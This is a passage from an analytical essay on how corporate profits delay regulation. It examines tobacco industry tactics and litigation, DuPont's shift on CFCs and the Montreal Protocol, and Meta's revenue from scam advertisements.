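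The companies sometimes gained influence over research without paying for it. The National Cancer Institute invited their representatives onto the committee that planned its search for a less hazardous cigarette, because it assumed the companies wanted to sell one. Decades later, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) commissioned a report on such products from the Institute of Medicine. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute* found that the companies presented carefully prepared messages to the institute's committee and were satisfied with the result.

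### A penny a cigarette

Robert Proctor, a Stanford historian who has testified against tobacco companies, estimated in the journal *Tobacco Control* in 2012 that a cigarette maker earns about $10,000 for each death its products cause. People worldwide smoked about six trillion cigarettes a year, and smoking killed about six million people a year, or one for every million cigarettes. The makers earned about a penny of profit on each cigarette, or about $10,000 per million.

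The ratio of deaths to cigarettes is plausible. Someone who smokes 20 a day for 50 years smokes 365,000 cigarettes. If smoking kills about half of such people, as Doll's later research suggests, there is about one death for every 730,000 cigarettes. Proctor's method is rougher, because it divides a year's deaths by the same year's sales, although most of those deaths result from cigarettes smoked decades earlier.

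The penny of profit per cigarette is a world average, and cigarettes sold in the United States now earn far more. Altria, which sells Marlboro there, reported operating income of about $10.7 billion from smokeable products in 2023 on about 76 billion cigarettes, or roughly 14 cents each and $140,000 per million. Political spending is small by comparison. Even at a penny each, profits at the 1997 rate of 476 billion cigarettes shipped in the United States would have matched the research council's whole $300 million in about 23 days, though many of the council's dollars dated from earlier years, when a dollar was worth more.

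### Front groups and voluntary promises

By the 1990s politicians had become wary of tobacco lobbyists. *The Creation of Industry Front Groups* (Apollonio and Bero, 2007) uses about 200 documents to show that R.J. Reynolds responded by creating a group that hardly mentioned tobacco. In early 1994 the FDA announced that it intended to regulate tobacco as a drug, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed limits on smoking at work. That October a public relations firm working for Reynolds proposed the group, a coalition called Get Government Off Our Back.

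The coalition's first members, in North Carolina, included tobacco growers and distributors. By early 1995 Reynolds and its consultants had a national list of 39 organisations, none with an obvious tobacco name. At least 18 of them had received tobacco money, including Citizens for a Sound Economy, which got an estimated $400,000 in 1994 alone. The coalition said it had grown from the grass roots. It held rallies in 12 states and asked legislators to sign a resolution against new regulation. Reynolds recruited a Florida state senator to speak at one rally without mentioning tobacco to him.

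In 1995 the US House of Representatives passed a freeze on new federal regulations in words that matched the coalition's resolution almost exactly. Apollonio and Bero found no evidence on whether the match was deliberate. They call the group "an unqualified success", which seems too strong. The House's freeze never became law, and the FDA issued its tobacco rule in 1996. OSHA withdrew its proposal in 2001, but that was about six years after Reynolds had lost interest in the coalition.

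Philip Morris also recruited other industries. When Massachusetts moved to require cigarette companies to disclose their ingredients, Philip Morris polled the public to find out which businesses would be the most effective allies, according to *Hiding in the Shadows*. Recruiting them made a rule about cigarettes look like a threat to business in general.

Voluntary promises served a similar purpose. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document, written for a large British tobacco company, showing that the companies knew their voluntary codes on marketing and labels were ineffective. They promoted the codes to avoid binding rules and keep their access to governments. In the United States, they ran a campaign that supposedly helped parents stop children from smoking, and introduced it in states considering limits on marketing to young people.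 *Harmful Marketing* concludes that the campaign was really aimed at political leaders.

### The labelling law and the lawsuits

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. That June the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered cigarette companies to warn that smoking may cause death, on packs from January 1965 and in advertisements from July 1965. The companies went to Congress, which overrode the FTC with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965. The act required a milder caution on packs and, for four years, stopped the FTC from requiring any warning in advertisements. It also barred any other government body from requiring a different "statement relating to smoking and health" on packs.

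Congress widened the pre-emption in 1969 to stop states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds. It also banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971, a ban the companies had offered to accept. Since 1967, broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements had been required to air anti-smoking messages too, and most of these messages disappeared along with the advertisements. Cigarette consumption per person had fallen while the messages ran, and it rose again for the next few years.

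The warning on the pack also helped the companies in court, where they argued that smokers knew the risk and chose to take it. Smokers and their families filed more than 800 lawsuits between 1954 and 1994. Juries found for the plaintiff in two of them, and appeals courts overturned both verdicts. The companies refused to settle and fought every motion. A lawyer for Reynolds explained in a 1988 memo that the company won by "making that other son of a bitch spend all of his" money.

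Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker with lung cancer, sued in 1983 and died the next year. In 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000, the first such award against a cigarette company. An appeal court overturned the award. The Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that the labelling law blocked only some of the claims, and her family then dropped the case rather than pay for another trial. A lawyer working for a third of the award would have earned about $133,000 for nine years of work that cost millions. Few lawyers would take a similar case on those terms, so a company that spends heavily on one lawsuit can deter many others.

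### The McCain bill

By 1997 most of the states had sued the companies, which agreed that year to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years in return for limits on their liability. The deal needed an act of Congress. Senator John McCain's bill of 1998 would have raised the payment to $516 billion, added $1.10 to the price of a pack over five years and given the FDA authority over cigarettes. The companies withdrew their support that April and spent about $40 million on advertisements that attacked the bill as a tax on working people. In June, 57 senators voted to end debate, three fewer than the bill needed.

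The bill would have cost the companies an average of $20.6 billion a year. The advertising campaign and all of the industry's federal lobbying in 1998 together cost about as much as two days of those payments. Five months later the companies settled with the states for much less, and Congress did not give the FDA authority over tobacco until 2009.

The campaign probably mattered, since three votes would have changed the result, but the bill had other problems. Some health advocates opposed giving the companies any protection from lawsuits, and the companies had little reason to support a bill without it. Senators had also attached tax cuts and anti-drug measures. Nobody has shown which senators, if any, changed their votes because of the advertisements.

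### Leaked documents and the states' lawsuits

The companies' legal position had begun to collapse in 1994. That April, seven chief executives swore to a congressional committee that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Within weeks, researchers and journalists had several thousand pages of Brown & Williamson's internal papers, which a paralegal named Merrell Williams had secretly copied. In one, from 1963, the company's chief lawyer had written that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

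Also in 1994, Mississippi sued the companies for what it had spent on treating sick smokers, and other states followed. The companies' best defence, that smokers had chosen to smoke, was much weaker against a state. A state could also combine the costs of thousands of patients in one claim, which made the case worth bringing, and it had too much money for the companies to exhaust. Liggett, the smallest of the major companies, settled in 1996 and 1997 and agreed to hand over documents. Courts forced the others to produce millions more pages, most of them in Minnesota's case. By the time of Apollonio and Bero's research, the public could read more than 40 million pages.

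In November 1998 the four largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. They agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years and to keep paying after that. They stopped using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising, and closed the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying body. The other four states had already settled separately for about $40 billion. Together, the settlements came to less than half of what McCain's bill would have cost.

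The companies immediately raised the wholesale price of cigarettes by 45 cents a pack, so smokers paid for most of the settlement. The agreement was still a real correction because the price rise reduced smoking, even though it cost shareholders relatively little.

### The states' stake in cigarette sales

The agreement also gave the states a financial interest in cigarette sales. Each year's payment depends on how many cigarettes the participating companies ship in the whole country, compared with 1997. If *V* is this year's shipments and *V*₀ is shipments in 1997, the formula multiplies the base payment by

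1 − 0.98 × (1 − *V*/*V*₀).

If shipments fall by half, the states receive 51% of the base payment. A separate inflation adjustment raises payments by at least 3% a year. The states' income therefore grows if shipments fall by less than about 3% a year and shrinks if they fall faster.

This gives a single state little reason to tolerate smoking. A state with 1% of national sales that halved its smoking would cut national sales by 0.5% and lose about 0.5% of its payment, though it would also lose half of its cigarette tax revenue. A national measure that cut sales everywhere, or anything that stopped the companies from paying, would cost all the states much more. Many states made this worse by selling bonds backed by future payments, which gave them the money up front but meant that investors could lose money if smoking fell.

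The states acted on this interest in a dispute over an appeal bond. A defendant that loses a lawsuit usually has to post a bond for the full judgment to avoid paying it during the appeal. In March 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers of "light" cigarettes, and set the bond at $12 billion. The company warned that it might go bankrupt and miss a payment of about $2.6 billion due to the states the next month. More than 30 state attorneys general, whose offices had recently sued the company, asked the court for a smaller bond. The judge reduced the bond, and the Illinois Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005.

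Legislatures extended this protection more widely. Florida had already capped appeal bonds at $100 million in 2000, shortly before a Miami jury ordered the companies to pay smokers $145 billion, a verdict that higher courts later threw out. Altria has since told investors that 47 states either limit such bonds or require none. A cap is defensible because a company should not have to go bankrupt before a higher court can review the verdict. But states adopted many of these caps while they depended on the defendants for income, and the caps made large verdicts less threatening to the companies.

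### The racketeering judgment and the law of 2009

The federal government sued the companies in 1999 under a racketeering law written for organised crime. In August 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had conspired for about 50 years to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. She wrote that they had sold their product "with zeal, with deception, with a single-minded focus on their financial success".

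The judgment cost the companies little. The government had asked for $280 billion of past profits, but an appeals court had ruled in 2005 that the law allowed only remedies against future violations. Kessler ordered the companies to stop using terms such as "light" and to publish corrective statements about the harm of smoking. The companies appealed and then disputed the wording, and the statements did not appear in newspapers and on television until November 2017.

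The Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the FDA authority over cigarettes. The agency had claimed this authority in 1996, but tobacco companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in 2000 that Congress had never granted it. Philip Morris supported the 2009 act. Its main rivals opposed it, pointing out that limits on advertising and new products would help Philip Morris, which already sold the most cigarettes. The act stopped the FDA from banning cigarettes outright and exempted menthol from a ban on flavours.

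### Graphic warnings

The 2009 act also directed the FDA to require nine new warnings with colour pictures of what smoking does. American packs still do not carry them, and instead have the text warnings that Congress wrote in 1984.

The FDA issued its first rule requiring picture warnings on cigarette packs in 2011. A federal appeals court struck it down on free speech grounds in 2012, because the agency had not shown that the pictures would reduce smoking. The FDA took until August 2019 to propose a replacement. When it issued the final rule in March 2020, it said the purpose was to improve public understanding, not to reduce smoking. This helped the rule survive a new free speech challenge, which the Fifth Circuit appeals court rejected in 2024.

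The companies then won on other grounds. In 2025 a judge in Texas postponed the rule, and another in Georgia struck it down because the FDA had not disclosed important data during the public comment period. On August 18, 2026, the Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas postponement. In *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration*, Judge Willett (2026) wrote that Congress had listed nine warnings and that the FDA probably had no power to require eleven, as its rule did. The government's appeal in the Georgia case is pending before another court. *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Regulatory Oversight, predicts that packs will stay free of pictures for the foreseeable future.

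Robert Califf, a cardiologist who used to lead the FDA, writes in *Smoke and Mirrors* (2026) that the delay may lead to thousands of deaths, and notes that 140 countries already require graphic warnings. But the FDA did not estimate lives saved in its rule. It estimated that compliance would cost about $1.6 billion over ten years and described the benefit only as better understanding. The agency had good legal reasons to write the rule this way, but as a result there is no official estimate of how much the companies' lawsuits have harmed the public.

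### The menthol rule

Menthol cools the throat and makes smoke less harsh. More than a third of the cigarettes sold in the United States contain it, and about 80% of Black smokers smoke menthols. In 2022 the FDA proposed banning menthol cigarettes. Researchers have estimated that a ban could prevent 650,000 early deaths over four decades.

The agency received 175,000 comments in three months. A Rutgers University team found that 97% were form letters against the ban, and that nearly half of these letters used language from Altria or Reynolds campaigns, according to The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026). Only 2% of the comments were unique. The FDA said it needed ample time to review the comments and missed its deadlines in August 2023 and March 2024. In April 2024 the Biden administration postponed the ban indefinitely, citing the "immense amount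 of feedback". The Trump administration withdrew the proposal in 2025, and menthol cigarettes remain legal under federal law.

The letters themselves probably did not stop the rule. Steven Balla, who studies regulation at George Washington University, told The Examination that such campaigns usually have little effect, because agencies respond to the substance of comments rather than their number. Identical letters also take little time to sort. Joe Biden was running for re-election and needed Black voters, and he might have postponed the ban solely because some of them might have resented losing the cigarettes they smoked. But the industry had also influenced this calculation, since some of the civil rights and law enforcement groups that lobbied the White House against the ban had received tobacco money.

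### Reynolds' donations

Reynolds made its largest known political donations as the menthol rule stalled. During the 2024 race, its subsidiary RAI Services gave $10 million to the super PAC Make America Great Again Inc., according to federal election records used in the National Committee Against Smoking's *Tobacco industry is largest donor to Donald Trump's campaign* (2025). It was the largest corporate donation in support of Trump's campaign.

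If Americans buy 150 billion cigarettes a year and a third are menthol, menthol cigarettes would earn the industry roughly $7 billion a year at Altria's margin of 14 cents per cigarette. If a ban had cost the companies only a tenth of that, because most smokers switched to ordinary cigarettes, the $10 million donation would equal about five days of the lost profit. But Biden had postponed the ban before Trump won, so the donation can't explain the first part of the delay. It looks more like insurance against a revival of the ban under Kamala Harris. The Denver Gazette's *Tobacco giant banking on Trump curbing plans to ban menthol cigarettes* reported that she had supported a ban in a 2018 letter.

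Tobacco interests kept donating after the election, giving $6 million in 2025 to the super PAC and Trump's inauguration (Tahir 2026, *Trump Bought Tobacco Stocks and Raked In Industry Donations*). Reynolds gave the super PAC another $5 million on April 30, 2026. Two days later, one of its executives and two of its lobbyists had lunch with Trump, who telephoned senior health officials to complain about the FDA's regulation of e-cigarettes, according to Mediaite's *Trump's FDA Reversed Policy on Flavored Vapes*. On May 8 the FDA announced a more permissive policy, and on May 12 its commissioner, who had refused to approve flavoured vapes, resigned. The new policy lets some manufacturers sell vapes and nicotine pouches without the licence the law requires (Rumney 2026, *US senators question Big Tobacco on lobbying related to FDA policy shift*).

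The timing suggests a link but is weak evidence of one. The White House denies any link, and Trump had already promised during the 2024 campaign to "save" vaping. Unlicensed vapes, mostly from China, were widely sold, and Altria argues that legal products will displace them. Vapes are much less toxic than cigarettes, so the policy could reduce deaths if smokers switch, even if Reynolds bought it. It could also create new addicts if teenagers take up vaping. *Vape critics accuse RJ Reynolds of marketing to kids* (Lim, 2026) reports that by October a Reynolds subsidiary was promoting fruit-flavoured pods with colourful, scented mailers. Altria and Reynolds subsidiaries have also gone to court to overturn the FDA's licensing rule, and the FDA (2026) announced on September 28 that it was reviewing its experience with that rule.

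### Intent, effect and the other causes

The documents show, about as firmly as historical evidence can, that executives knew smoking was dangerous and addictive, paid to create doubt about it, and offered voluntary codes they expected to fail. A federal judge reached much the same conclusion after hearing the companies' defence.

The effect on the correction lag is much less certain, but several of the delays at least have dates.

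| Measure | Delay | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Health warnings in cigarette advertisements | 7 years (1965 to 1972) | Tobacco-state members of Congress would have opposed the FTC anyway |
| FDA authority over cigarettes | 13 years (1996 to 2009) | The Supreme Court found that the FDA had no such authority under existing law |
| Corrective statements | 11 years (2006 to 2017) | Appeals are slow in any large case |
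| Graphic warnings | 5 years so far (from June 2021) | The FDA may have broken the law in writing its rule |

These periods overlap, so they can't be added together. Some also matter more than others, since a warning in an advertisement probably saves fewer lives than a large price rise. The FDA took about seven years to replace its first rule on graphic warnings, and the companies' lawsuits did not cause most of that delay.

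Addiction is the strongest rival explanation for the lag as a whole. *Permissive nicotine regulation as a complement to traditional tobacco control*, from 2005, points out that tobacco use spread even where kings executed people for it, and says prohibition is impossible in practice. That may be right about a ban, but the paper also expressed doubt that traditional tobacco control could bring large further gains in the United States, where the share of adults who smoke has since fallen from about 21% to about 11%. Addiction is also not independent of the companies, which designed the cigarettes and denied for decades that nicotine was addictive.

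Politicians also had reasons other than money to side with the tobacco industry. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and few politicians would have wanted to anger so many voters. Members of Congress from tobacco-growing states had farmers to protect and often held senior positions on committees. Companies gave money to both parties, and members of both voted with the industry, but some of them would have done so without the contributions.

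Tax revenue explains only part of the delay in reducing smoking. *Tobacco industry and public health responses to state and local efforts* shows that opponents of local plans to end tobacco sales, in places from Hawaii to Massachusetts, have often warned of lost taxes. Losing that revenue is a reason not to ban cigarettes, but a higher cigarette tax usually both raises more money and reduces smoking, so a government that cared only about revenue would have raised the tax sooner.

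The companies' campaign probably did most of its damage in its first ten years, when much of the public was still undecided. In 1958 only 44% of Americans told Gallup that smoking causes cancer. By 1968, four years after the Surgeon General's report, 78% did. If the companies had admitted the danger in 1954, many people would probably have believed it years earlier. Americans smoked about 4.5 trillion cigarettes from 1954 to 1963. At Proctor's ratio of one death per million cigarettes, a 10% cut in smoking would have prevented about 450,000 deaths, and a 20% cut about 900,000. The right percentage is unknown, because some smokers would have carried on regardless, and many doctors smoked too.

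## Chlorofluorocarbons and the industry that stopped resisting

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and leaded gasoline came from the same team at the same General Motors laboratory at about the same time (Multinational Monitor, 1990). CFCs don't burn, aren't toxic, and hardly react with anything. DuPont sold them as Freon. By the mid-1970s, other companies were using them to cool refrigerators, propel hairspray, blow foam and clean electronic parts, and DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

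In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that CFCs would destroy ozone in the stratosphere, which shields people, animals and crops from ultraviolet light. Because the gases are so stable, almost nothing removes them from the lower atmosphere. They drift upwards until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms (Cl), which attack ozone (O₃) in two steps:

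Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step frees the chlorine atom again, so one atom can destroy a very large number of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, and that even if production did not grow, their concentration would rise to 10 to 30 times its level at the time. This was a calculation, and nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. But if it was right, waiting for proof would commit governments to decades of further damage.

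### Doubt, and the aerosol ban of 1978

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes a familiar first response from the chemical companies. They put $3–5 million into academic research, and DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. A DuPont spokesman said that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people. In a June 1975 newspaper advertisement, the company promised to stop making any CFC that reputable evidence showed to be a health hazard. Two weeks later, its chairman called the ozone-depletion theory "utter nonsense" in a trade magazine, according to *Du Pont*, a case study by critics of the company.

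The campaign failed to protect spray cans, then the largest use of CFCs. In 1975 the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs, and other big brands followed. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and a federal ban took effect in October 1978, a little over four years after Molina and Rowland's paper. American consumption of CFCs fell by half, according to Smith (1998), and DuPont lost a third of its CFC business.

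This correction was quick mainly because CFC spray cans were easy to replace. Shoppers could buy pump sprays or sticks, and aerosol makers could use other propellants. DuPont's customers had no stake in CFCs themselves, so Johnson Wax could win goodwill by dropping CFCs while DuPont bore most of the loss.

### The Alliance of 1980

Refrigerators and air conditioners were harder to change. In November 1979 the National Academy of Sciences estimated eventual ozone loss at 16.5%, and in April 1980 the EPA announced plans to freeze all CFC production at 1979 levels, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. That year DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of producers and users that opposed further American rules, and the freeze never took effect.

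The Alliance may not deserve much of the credit. The Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, disliked new regulation. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss to 2–4%. The public had also lost interest once CFCs were gone from spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the industry no longer needed a lobbying organisation to discourage new rules.

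DuPont's decision to stop looking for substitutes may have mattered more. Smith reports that the company spent $3–4 million a year on the search in the late 1970s and nothing in the early 1980s. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) puts the spending at $70 million for the second half of the 1970s. But a DuPont spokeswoman said in 1987 that the company had spent $15 million by then, which fits Smith's figure far better.

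In a September 1986 position statement, DuPont acknowledged that by 1980 it had found several compounds that met its environmental criteria and could replace CFCs in some uses. It blamed the lack of progress on the market and regulatory policy, which had provided no incentive to switch. That was true, since customers wouldn't pay more for a substitute while CFCs were cheap and legal. But DuPont didn't mention that it had helped oppose the rules that would have given customers a reason to switch.

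### From a ceiling to a phase-out

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. The "hole" covered an area roughly as large as the United States, where about 40% of the ozone had been lost. None of the models had predicted it. World CFC production was also growing again. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joseph Steed and Mack McFarland, calculated that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. Senior managers accepted their advice, and that September the company publicly supported a worldwide limit on emissions.

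Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It froze CFC consumption at 1986 levels from July 1989 and then cut it in two steps, by 20% by mid-1994 and by another 30% by mid-1999. The United States had asked for a 95% cut. DuPont supported the treaty, but its spokeswoman still said cuts were unnecessary because there was "no imminent hazard", according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*.

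DuPont gave up this position within a few weeks in early 1988. Three senators had reminded the company of its 1970s promise, and in early March its chairman, Richard Heckert, answered that the evidence did not call for dramatic reductions. On March 15 an international panel that included McFarland reported that ozone had already fallen by up to 3% over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On March 24 DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs altogether, but set no date. *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* quoted David Doniger, an environmental lawyer, as saying, "A late conversion is better than no conversion at all."

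In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 industrialised countries brought the date forward to 1996. The correction lag was 22 years, though the industry had stopped opposing limits after 12. The Montreal Protocol has halted 99% of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

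### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont had little to lose by giving up CFCs. Its CFC sales were about $600 million a year, or 2% of its revenue, with an after-tax operating margin of only about 3% in the early 1980s. At that margin, those sales earned about $18 million a year. Hoechst, the largest German producer, got only 0.5% of its revenue from CFCs. DuPont's small stake helps explain why it could afford to give in, but not why it waited until 1986. CFCs were probably a minor business for DuPont in 1980 too, when it helped found the Alliance, and their margins were even thinner in the late 1970s.

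According to Smith, DuPont's CFC patents expired in the 1940s. This rules out the popular story that the company turned against CFCs because its patents were running out.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont expected to make more money from substitutes than from CFCs. CFCs had become a cheap bulk product made by too many factories, whereas the substitutes would be specialised chemicals that only a few large companies could produce. The industry projected that they would cost 5 to 10 times as much as the common CFCs, though DuPont's spokeswoman said two to five times in 1987. Customers would also buy less, and DuPont hoped to meet up to 40% of former CFC demand with one family of substitutes, the HCFCs. Selling 40% of the old volume would have brought in 80% of the old revenue at twice the price, and double the old revenue at five times the price.

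DuPont's spending on substitutes also suggests that it hoped for large profits from them. By 1993 it had invested more than $500 million in them. A 10% return on that sum would be $50 million a year, nearly three times what CFCs had been earning. But by then DuPont expected governments to end the CFC business whatever it did, so the investment might have made sense even at a lower return.

The weakness of this explanation is that DuPont had known about its most promising substitute for years. According to Dialogue Earth, it identified HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine, as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, the year it helped to found the Alliance. But DuPont did not have a finished product waiting in 1986, though some European competitors suspected it did. Smith finds that its research spending on substitutes, relative to sales, stayed below half the company average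 until after the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that in 1988 DuPont still expected safety tests to take at least five years, and that one promising solvent had just turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals. Grist (2011), citing the political scientist Edward Parson's history of the negotiations, also says that no economically viable alternatives existed when governments passed the rules.

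Fear of US-only rules fits the 1986 timing better. American producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the aerosol ban, while European companies kept selling CFCs for sprays. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had then sued the EPA for failing to act on its 1980 finding that other uses of CFCs were dangerous too. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the agency settled and agreed to decide on domestic production by 1986. Steed and the head of the Alliance both thought that strict American rules were coming unless the industry acted first. A treaty would also bind DuPont's foreign competitors and would probably be milder. DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA wanted ten.

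The ozone hole probably influenced DuPont more through politics than through the company's own reading of the science. In its statement of September 1986, DuPont didn't mention the hole and said that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years. It argued for a limit because production was growing. The science seems to have had a more direct effect in March 1988, when Heckert refused a phase-out before the panel's report and the company accepted one nine days after it. A DuPont manager later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial consequences that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont made the real decision in 1986, but that is hard to reconcile with Heckert's refusal. It seems more likely that the report changed managers' minds about how quickly to act, and that two years of planning for substitutes had made the change easy to accept.

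Reputation seems to have mattered least. The senators' letter embarrassed DuPont, but it first refused their request. Once DuPont had decided, its head of external affairs pushed for a quick announcement so that the company would get the credit before its rivals did.

### When correction pays

These explanations fit together if one asks what a year of delay was worth to DuPont. Let *π* be the yearly profit from the harmful product and *σ* the yearly profit the company expects after correction. A year of delay is then worth

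*π* − *σ*.

The earlier example, in which six months of delay earned a company $500 million, assumed that *σ* was zero. That was nearly true of Ethyl, which had little else to sell, but not of General Motors, which could sell cars that ran on unleaded fuel. If *σ* equals *π*, the company has no financial reason to pay for delay. If *σ* is larger, the company gains by helping to speed up the correction. The revenue loop therefore weakens when the firm with political power expects to earn as much after correction as before.

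A profitable substitute is not enough by itself. DuPont couldn't have sold one at five times the price while its rivals still offered CFCs, so it needed a rule that bound every producer. In 1980 it had the chemistry but no prospect of such a rule outside the United States, and by 1986 it had that prospect too.

Buyers also had to accept the higher price, which was fairly easy because the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or an air conditioner. A tax on CFCs also narrowed the price gap. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that most CFCs cost between 50 cents and $1.60 a pound and that Congress planned a fee rising to $2 a pound in 1991. A 60-cent CFC would then cost $2.60, not far below the $3 price of a substitute that cost five times as much as the untaxed CFC. Maxwell and Briscoe count the tax as a loss for DuPont because it took some of the extra profit from scarce CFCs,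 but it must also have helped to sell the replacements.

DuPont's later behaviour supports this account. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFCs by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. DuPont planned to start commercial production of a substitute, HFC-134a, at the end of 1990. In 1991 its executives encouraged the EPA to move faster, and President Bush then set the end of 1995 as the American deadline. New measurements over the Arctic also strengthened the case for speed, so the substitute was not the only change.

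A company acts on the profits it expects, and DuPont expected too much from its new solvents. Electronics companies didn't wait for them and learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions, or not to clean them at all. World consumption of CFC-113, the main solvent, fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Falkner argues that the producers never found a solution in which everybody won, and that the treaty was a second-best outcome for them after more than ten years of resistance.

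### Delay before and after the conversion

Critics object that DuPont changed sides only after gaining years of sales. The freeze that the EPA proposed in 1980 would have come about nine years before the treaty's, but it would have covered only American production, and world production stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983 anyway. The lost work on substitutes probably did more harm. DuPont said in 1986 that it could bring alternatives to market in about five years given the right incentives. On that estimate, work that continued from 1980 could have produced them around 1985, about five years before DuPont's first HFC-134a plant was due to open. The industry's share of the blame for those five years depends on whether the Reagan administration would have acted without industry opposition, which seems doubtful.

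The substitutes also caused new problems. HCFCs destroy ozone too, though much less than CFCs do, and in 1990 DuPont urged Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could soon replace them. That year governments asked countries only to stop using HCFCs by 2040, and by 2020 if possible. By 1995 industrialised countries had agreed to phase them out by 2020, but let companies keep supplying them for existing equipment until 2030. HFC-134a, another substitute, does not destroy ozone but is a far stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide, weight for weight.

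DuPont had a reason to prefer substitutes that few others could make, whether or not they were the safest. In 1992 the environmental group Greenpeace and a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, DKK Scharfenstein, agreed to build refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons, which do not harm ozone. By 1996 hydrocarbon models had 90% of the German market for household refrigerators. They failed in the United States, where safety rules effectively kept them out and manufacturers had already chosen HFC-134a.

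In December 2020, some thirty years after critics first warned about the effect of HFCs on the climate, Congress gave the EPA authority to phase them down. Much of the industry supported the change, Courthouse News reported. By then Chemours, which DuPont had spun off in 2015, had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the next generation of coolants, known as HFOs. Its chief executive met the head of the EPA in May 2017 to discuss them. The Intercept (2018) reported that Chemours wanted the agency's help both to promote HFOs and to hold off more environmentally friendly alternatives.

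## Social media and Meta's advertising revenue

Meta Platforms owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which more than three billion people use every day. Its services are mostly free, and it earns nearly all its money from advertising. In 2025 it had revenue of $201 billion and a net profit of about $60 billion. DuPont could give up CFCs partly because they brought in only 2% of its revenue. Meta has no other large source of revenue, so almost any rule about whose advertisements it may run, or how long people may spend scrolling, affects its main source of income.

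Critics accuse Meta of profiting from fraud against its users and from harm to teenagers' mental health. Criminals buy advertisements on its platforms and use them to steal from users. Meta and its critics agree that this fraud is harmful but disagree about how much the company should do to stop it. Scientists disagree about how far Facebook and Instagram damage teenagers' mental health.

### What scam advertisements earn

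Most of what outsiders know about the fraud comes from internal documents that Reuters described in November and December 2025, in stories that won Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham a Pulitzer Prize. In late 2024 Meta projected that advertisements for scams, illegal casinos and banned goods, including medical products, would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. According to an estimate in another document, Meta earned about $7 billion a year from "higher risk" scam advertisements alone, which show clear signs of fraud. Users saw 15 billion of these a day.

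Meta replied that the documents "present a selective view". Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said a later review had produced a lower figure, but declined to disclose it. But executives had used the 10.1% estimate to set targets for cutting the share to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

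Meta's rules let much of the fraud through. The company banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. If the systems are well calibrated, nine out of ten advertisers they rate as 90% likely to be fraudulent are fraudsters, and Meta kept selling to all ten. A high threshold protects honest businesses from mistaken bans, but it also protects Meta's revenue. Meta charged suspected fraudsters more to win its advertising auctions, which was supposed to deter them. Stone said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue after this change. Uren (2025) objects in *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal* that the surcharge also gives Meta a reason to accept risky advertisements.

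The documents also show that Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion over these advertisements. One document from November 2024 put revenue from scam advertisements with "higher legal risk" at $3.5 billion every six months, and said that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. At that rate, Meta would earn back a $1 billion fine in 52 days. The same document said that Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

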